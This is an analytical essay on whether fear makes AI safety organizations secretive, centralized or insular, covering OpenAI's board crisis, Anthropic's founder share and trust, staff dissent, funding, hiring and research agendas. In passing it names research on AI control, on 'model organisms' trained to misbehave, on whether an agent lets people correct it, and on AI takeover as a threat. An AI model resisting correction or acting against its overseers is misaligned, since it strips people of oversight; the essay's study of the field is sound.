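The employees' reaction fits the 1981 model better than the board's does, because they united behind their leader. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned, and Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they had good reason to expect to win. But they faced the collapse of their company, and many stood to make money from a planned sale of employee shares, so either loyalty or self-interest would have led them to sign.

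Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. The directors could still fire him under OpenAI's formal rules, but they now knew that most of the staff might leave with him. A researcher who looked only at those rules would have missed this change in who had control.

### Anthropic's founder share

Before Anthropic began selling shares to the public, its board had seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elected four of the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, shortly before the offering, describes the structure that replaced this one.

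| | Before the offering | After the offering |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | Elected four of seven directors | Elects a majority of directors |
| **Seven co-founders** | Had no extra votes | Hold one share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, including the election of the other directors |
| **Outside investors** | Preferred shareholders elected one director | Can't decide a vote unless the founders are deadlocked |

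The founders' share gives them votes but no money. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that its votes follow the public's if most founders can't agree. The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their holding company for 90 days.

Control over most shareholder votes has therefore moved to fewer people, as threat-rigidity predicts. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the purpose was to protect the company's leaders from pressure by outside shareholders. Anthropic then asked its existing shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The founders benefited from the decision but did not make it entirely alone.

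The threat that preceded the plan for extra votes came from selling shares to the public, which puts any founder at risk of losing control, whatever the company makes. Fear of AI is harder to connect to the timing. Anthropic's alignment lead warned in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, but the plan was already public in August. People at Anthropic had worried about AI since its founding, so the dates show only that this warning didn't prompt the plan.

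The structure is also common. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. Lichtenberg reports that such companies have tended to outperform similar stocks. If about half of all technology companies have this structure anyway, finding it at Anthropic is weak evidence of fear. Even if every frightened company had it, finding it could only about double the odds that Anthropic was frightened.

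Money is not an obvious motive for the founders. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, owned only about 2 percent of the company, according to *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026). But his small stake gives him a good reason to want extra votes, because he could easily be outvoted without them. Founders may want control because they enjoy it, because they trust their own judgment about AI, or both.

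If Anthropic had wanted only to protect its mission from shareholders, it could have given the 50.1 percent to the trust. That might have concentrated control even more, since the trust has only five seats and one was empty, but it would have given more power to people with no stake in the company. Knowing whether the founders considered this option, and why they rejected it, would reveal more about their motives than the structure does.

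The trust is the unusual part of the arrangement, and it limits the founders' power less in practice than it appears to. One of its four board seats was vacant before the offering, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Amodei could break a tie. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust under the new rules. They could use their votes much as Altman and OpenAI's staff used the threat of leaving to defeat their board.

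Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so nobody yet knows whether the trust would oppose the founders in a serious dispute.

### Disagreement among staff

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. She found that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be safely released. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. These doubts and disagreements suggest that threat has not made the companies uniform.

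Several employees said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared that their leaders would put profit before safety. These complaints fit the 1981 model's prediction about dissent, but not the claim that these companies have become rigid.

Dissent may be easier in a field where skilled people can find another job quickly. People who speak anonymously to a reporter may also do so because nobody inside their organization will listen. To find out, a researcher would need to know whether the same people had raised their concerns at work and whether any decision had changed as a result.

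OpenAI and Anthropic say they have made some decisions that put safety or security ahead of speed. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security, and that it might hold back again even at a cost. Altman also publicly praised a proposal by his chief scientist for limits on AI development across the industry. So leaders are at least discussing options that would hurt their businesses.

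One option under debate is to use the strongest models only inside the companies that build them. This would keep a dangerous model away from the public, but far fewer outsiders could find its faults. As Anthropic pointed out, keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. A company might keep a model internal out of caution, or because it could use the model to get further ahead of its rivals. If caution were the reason, the company should also limit what its own staff do with the model.

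### How to tell the explanations apart

Besides threat-rigidity, the main possible explanations for secrecy at non-profits are the danger of publishing, a wish to save time, and habit. To test whether danger explains MIRI's policy, outside experts could rate how dangerous its published and withheld results are, without knowing which were which. If MIRI kept harmless results private as often as dangerous ones, danger alone would not explain the policy. Other safety non-profits, such as METR and Apollo Research, publish much of their work. If their staff are as frightened as MIRI's, fear is not enough to make an organization secretive.

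Companies have more reasons to keep secrets and to centralize control, and each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | What a company would do | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of publishing | Withhold findings that could help people do harm, and publish embarrassing ones that couldn't | Outside ratings of what it withheld |
| Trade secrets | Withhold valuable methods until rivals have them | Whether it publishes once rivals catch up |
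| Security | Limit access to models and code, but let staff criticize | Who lost access, and whether an attack or leak came first |
| Law | Stay silent while it could be liable | Lawyers' advice, and conduct in countries with different rules |
| Founders' interests | Leave founders in charge even when others could protect the mission as well | Structures it considered and rejected |
| Ordinary growth | Add rules and managers as it hires | Companies of the same size with no safety mission |
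| Threat-rigidity | Consult fewer people and sources soon after fear rises, and more once it falls | Meeting records and staff surveys from before and after |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, OpenAI's lawyers might have advised it to wait before emailing Services Australia, while frightened executives stopped asking anyone else for advice. The messages from the 29 days between 12 August and 10 September should show who asked for the delay, whether anyone objected, and whether the decision-makers heard the objections.

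## Insularity and the range of research agendas in AI safety

According to the threat-rigidity thesis, organizations under threat restrict information, tighten control, and become more likely to fall back on the responses they know best. An AI safety organization might therefore keep working with familiar people and methods when new ones would serve it better.

We can measure how insular a field is by counting how many of its co-authors, citations, new employees, grants and places to publish come from inside it. Suppose the hypothetical institute hired nine of its twelve researchers from the same training program. It would be insular, but as with secrecy, fear is a good explanation only if the institute hired more widely before its staff became alarmed, or if similar institutes in calmer fields hire more widely now. Most studies of AI safety take a single measurement, so they can't show whether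 fear is the cause.

### Who works with whom

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the field's social ties qualitatively, using its forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources) and related ideas had merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. For example, a student might join a reading group, find the forums through it, take a job at an AI company and then read safety papers on the same forums.

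*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites this study as evidence that the field relies heavily on trust and reputation and could become a monoculture. That is a reasonable worry, but Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, so their study can't show that AI safety is unusually close-knit. They also trace the community back to the early 2000s, long before recent AI systems caused alarm. It was small then, and most academics who had heard of it thought it was eccentric, so its members had few colleagues to choose from except each other.

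Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how much AI safety researchers co-author with researchers in AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased or unaccountable decisions. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers from twelve computer science conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83 percent of co-author ties were between people in the same field.

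That figure probably exaggerates the divide, because Roytburg and Miller assigned authors to fields based on their papers. Writing a safety paper together makes both coauthors look more like safety researchers, whatever their backgrounds. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had randomly shuffled the authors' labels, but shuffling breaks the link between labels and papers, so it can't correct for this problem. They also classed 51 percent of the authors as mixed, which is hard to reconcile with two communities that don't mix.

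They also found that the best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest co-author chains between the two fields. Most of this reliance on a few people comes from the shape of the network and would exist without any divide, since the figure was still 53 percent with the field labels shuffled.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied 3,555 papers, about half from AI safety and half from AI ethics. They used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. About 95 percent scored low on both, a pattern they call disengagement.

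Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a low score doesn't show that anyone refused. A paper on how image classifiers cope with blurry photographs would score low because it has no reason to discuss ethics. The scores are also somewhat subjective. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored a sample themselves, they agreed only moderately with the model at first. Agreement improved after they read its explanations and changed some of their own scores.

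Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 60 percent of safety papers never refer to ethics research, while 75 percent of ethics papers never refer to safety research. Ethics papers were about four times as likely to reject the other field's approach outright, though fewer than 2 percent did so. If fear of extinction made researchers insular, safety researchers should be more insular than ethics researchers, who mostly worry about other things. By these figures, they are less insular. However, many of the safety papers are about ordinary reliability, and their authors may not fear extinction either.

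Co-authorship data could test the hypothesis more directly. If alarm makes researchers rely on people they know, the share of safety researchers' papers written with new co-authors should have fallen after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, while other machine learning researchers should show no such change.

### Money, jobs and places to publish

A few funders have always supplied much of the field's money. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a LessWrong post, lists 79 grants totaling $764 million. Coefficient Giving gave 23 percent of it, the UK government's AI safety institute 21 percent and the Survival and Flourishing Fund 19 percent. Until about 2023, nearly all the money came from philanthropists. Then the British, Canadian, Australian and other governments began to contribute, so an organization that loses one funder has more funders to approach than it did in 2020.

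This suggests that the field became less dependent on familiar funders as alarm about AI grew. But some of the government figures are announced budgets and not money spent, and the list misses a good deal. It credits Coefficient Giving with $177 million over about a decade. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in a publication about AI, reports that the same funder has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024 alone. Its true share is therefore probably higher than 23 percent. (It is also Transformer's main funder.)

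The evidence on hiring is mostly anecdotal. Transformer reports that METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, hired people from leading AI companies and from organizations close to effective altruism. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a small research team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew, because he had to investigate strangers. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, thirteen people with an average of 15 years' experience in law, policy, technology and similar work called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made.

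Thirteen people are too few to establish how hard the field is to enter, and some of the difficulty may come from the subject itself. One reader who replied to Transformer thought the criticism was a few years out of date. According to this reader, training organizations once recruited mainly through effective altruism and related communities, because most interested people were there, but now look outside them. BlueDot Impact, for example, advertises on LinkedIn. If the reader is right, recruitment has become less insular as AI has become more alarming.

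Many safety researchers publish first on LessWrong or on the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot where working on alignment isn't enough to become a member. In 2023, David Krueger, a professor who works on AI safety, listed the reasons researchers outside universities had given him for avoiding academic venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy.

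Being too busy is the reason for skipping peer review that comes closest to threat-rigidity. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects a drastic change in AI within two years may feel there is no time to spend on writing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months. But machine learning researchers in general now post their papers online before review because reviewing is slow and often poor, even though most of them aren't trying to prevent a catastrophe. A Transformer reader also pointed out that most graduates of MATS, a leading training program for safety researchers, do publish at a main conference.

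### More topics, fewer kinds of system

If safety researchers were falling back on familiar methods, the range of topics they study should shrink or at least stop growing. That range is wide if safety is defined broadly. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and sorted the risks they address into eight types. The largest group of papers covered systems that fail on noisy or unusual data. The smallest group, on undesirable behavior, included the work closest to existential risk, such as whether an AI agent would let people correct it. But the review left out the forums where much of that work appears, so it is weak evidence about organizations whose main purpose is to prevent extinction.

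*A genealogy of AI safety* covers more of their work. Its author searched a large collection of preprints for phrases typical of the field and of particular topics. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI systems. Human feedback here means training a system on people's judgments of its answers.

| Preprints found | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety as a whole | 351 | 427 | 890 | 2,191 | 3,813 |
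| Interpretability | 69 | 81 | 125 | 257 | 657 |
| Human feedback | 25 | 43 | 275 | 1,010 | 1,777 |

Interpretability grew about tenfold in these figures, roughly keeping pace with the field's elevenfold growth, although critics often complain that it has taken over the field. It was already popular in 2020, when *AI safety* (2020) found that interpretability, broadly defined, was the main source of growth in technical safety research. Papers on human feedback multiplied by about 70, but mostly because companies adopted it as a standard way to train their products. Each row comes from a different search, so dividing one by another would not give a reliable share of the field.

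The post also records when each line of research began. Several started in 2020 or later, including AI control, which means keeping a system from doing harm even if it tries to, and "model organisms", AI systems that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. Two of the oldest lines faded: agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealized agents, and broad philosophical work on humanity's future. The author counted 24 new organizations in 2024, most of them small and specialized.

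The field appears to be widening, although the author collected recent events in more detail than old ones, which exaggerates the growth. The post also reports that work on foundations and strategy fell from 67 percent of events to 6 percent, but that comparison is also weak because the earlier period contains only nine events.

Research on many different topics can still rest on one assumption. Interpretability, control and model organisms all mostly study neural networks of the kind companies already sell. If the first dangerous system works very differently, much of this research might be less useful than it looks. Agent foundations was meant to apply to any kind of system, so the field may have become somewhat less prepared for an unexpected kind of system even as it gained topics.

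Researchers also disagree more than their shared forums might suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) summarizes interviews with 17 experts about how AI might go wrong and what the field should do. Many gave the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals, but opposition to the standard views was stronger than the interviewer had expected. Seventeen people are too few to represent the field, but groupthink should have produced more agreement among them.

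### Narrower organizations in a wider field

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours, which had previously advised on careers in many causes, announced that it would focus its new effort on helping people work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of thinking. Its reasons were that AI companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030, the risks were large, and few people were working on them. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours promised to keep its existing material on other causes online. According to *80 000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a critical forum post, roughly 80 percent of new material would be about AGI.

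Measured by the number of causes, this is narrowing, and 80,000 Hours itself later wrote that it had "narrowed" its primary focus. The change also followed a rise in perceived threat, as the hypothesis requires. But unlike Gilbert's newspapers, which moved their money and kept their old routines, 80,000 Hours added some new routines as it shifted its effort. Around the same time, it started a video program and revived a service that finds candidates for jobs.

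In the critical post, the writer accepted that the decision might be justified but objected to the lack of transparency and outside input. If 80,000 Hours consulted few people who disagreed, that would be stronger evidence of rigidity than the decision itself. One reader's impression can't establish that it did, because an organization may consult widely in private.

Another forum user, untanglerfish, suggested a test of whether the change was an adaptation. 80,000 Hours could promise in advance to leave "emergency AGI response mode" if investment in AI fell below a set amount or progress missed a set target by 2030. If the organization had adapted to evidence, it should change back when the evidence changed. Arden Koehler, who works at 80,000 Hours, acknowledged that it is difficult to stay open to changing course while concentrating enough to get anything done.

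When MIRI turned to public communication in 2024, it gave up its dominant response, the mathematical research it had practiced for the past decade. The change could be called a return to an old habit only in the sense that MIRI had focused on public outreach until 2013, when, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, it moved to mathematics.

MIRI now talks to more kinds of people than before. In February 2026, Soares and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices. MIRI dropped a line of research that it no longer expected to succeed in time and looked for help outside the field, which is closer to adaptation than to rigidity. But its conclusions have changed less than its audience. If MIRI meets people only to persuade them, it could talk to many more of them without hearing a good argument against its view of AI.

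The growth of evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave, is the clearest case of adaptation. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists no grants specifically for evaluations before 2024 and about $97 million in such grants by the end of 2025. Roughly two-thirds of that money came from Canada, Australia and the European Union. Evaluations brought in new funders, employers and methods, but they made little sense until there were capable systems to test and governments that wanted the results.

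AI safety developed around technical and philosophical research but has shifted considerably toward governance, which covers laws, standards and company rules. Grants for AI governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that by February 2026, field leaders who answered a survey put advocacy, policy and governance first among their priorities.

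None of this contradicts the narrowing at 80,000 Hours. If the hypothetical institute drops two of its three topics and some of its researchers leave to start new institutes to work on the dropped topics, each organization is narrower than the original was, but the field still covers all three. A researcher who studied only the original institute would report rigidity, even though a count of topics across the field would show no change.

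### Reluctance to talk to outsiders

Insiders have long accused one another of avoiding politics. In a discussion on LessWrong, the researcher Andrew Critch complained that one or two dozen influential people around the forum had called governance work delusional or treated it that way. He said this made the subject stressful to bring up. One person called the complaint unfair, because the field of AI governance assumes that outsiders can recognize the danger. Another said that safety researchers he knew in Berkeley respected governance work. Critch agreed that he was describing a minority. All three may have been right about their own circles, and the 2026 survey suggests that the field has since sided against the skeptics.

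Alfour (2026), in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, accuses AI safety organizations of spending a decade finding clever reasons not to tell lawmakers plainly about the risk of extinction. He designed the lobbying plan of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI. Experts had warned him that politicians would find the subject too extreme, but ControlAI raised it with more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, and 112 of them backed its campaign.

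A commenter was unimpressed because, by his count, only 35 of the 112 sat in the 650-member House of Commons, and 33 members had just signed a motion about the dangers of chatbots. A signature may show only that a politician is uneasy about AI. Alfour replied that he had offered the numbers to show that the experts were wrong about what lawmakers would listen to. The numbers support that narrower claim. By March 2026, ControlAI had also briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States (ControlAI, 2026). But these numbers don't show that plain speaking changes laws or works better than the quieter approaches Alfour criticizes.

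There is also evidence that caution about the word "extinction" can be good judgment. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomized trial in March 2026 in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Reading about extinction did the least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. Members of the public reading alone may react differently from a lawmaker in a private briefing, so the trial's result and Alfour's claim could both be true.

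Even if Alfour is right about the avoidance, fear of extinction is an odd explanation for a refusal to mention extinction. He blames a taste for overly clever plans, a wish to look respectable, and friendships and interests tied to AI companies. The last two are about people's own standing, so if a threat caused the silence, it was probably a threat to reputations and careers.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues that the field should ally itself with people who worry about jobs, children and surveillance. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told the magazine that Congress will act on AI in any case, and that whichever groups organize will shape the law. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a popular movement would lose sight of existential risk and squander the field's reputation for expertise. His objection isn't obviously a sign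 of threat-rigidity, because a coalition could well trade away the goal of reducing existential risk.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade trying to get elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that some advocates have now turned to online video. One episode of the popular science show SciShow, sponsored by ControlAI, drew 1.8 million views.

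### When concentrating makes sense

One of Transformer's readers argued that every fast-moving field becomes a bubble, and that breaking it would stop progress. This is partly right, because an institute with time to develop only one method is right to concentrate on it, provided someone has compared the methods first.

A field takes a much greater risk when all its institutes work on the same method. Suppose four institutes can each try one method, and each method has an independent 20 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one method works is 59 percent if the institutes choose different methods, but it stays near 20 percent if they all choose the same one, although four teams would probably do somewhat better with it than one.

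A shortage of time can justify organizations that each pursue a narrow range of research, without justifying an insular field. Institutes that share friends, funders and forums are more likely to choose the same research agenda without noticing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh make a similar point in favor of some separation between safety and ethics, because communities that work apart can pursue different ideas.

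### Why researchers choose the same topics

Funders' preferences, rather than fear, might explain a narrow range of research agendas. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for interpretability misguided and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers close to them. But *A genealogy of AI safety* found only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, compared with $97 million for evaluations, so these grants can't explain much of the topic's growth. General grants and company salaries, which that figure excludes, might explain more of it, and Anthropic employs many interpretability researchers.

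Shared training could have the same effect without any funder intending it. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and many new researchers learn the methods their mentors already use. Researchers who study language processing have complained that newcomers to interpretability "reinvent" existing methods because they pay little attention to mainstream venues. This does restrict the information newcomers use, but beginners who haven't read the older literature will make the same mistake whether or not they are afraid. An organizer of another safety program told Transformer that the field's start-up mentality makes it overemphasize quick progress within the existing paradigm.

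Researchers also study what they can experiment on. Anyone with a modest budget can now run experiments on a capable language model, but there is no superintelligence to test. This would explain why so many newer topics involve existing models, and why agent foundations became less prominent once it was clear that advanced AI would probably come from large neural networks. If so, researchers who don't fear AI should have made a similar shift, and they did, as human feedback methods spread through ordinary machine learning.

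Finally, some approaches, such as MIRI's mathematics, may have lost support because they weren't working. In late 2025, Google DeepMind also announced that it was cutting back some of its interpretability work, even though the topic was popular and its researchers were good at it. If disappointing results were the reason, DeepMind cut back on something it did well, which a rigid organization would find hard to do.
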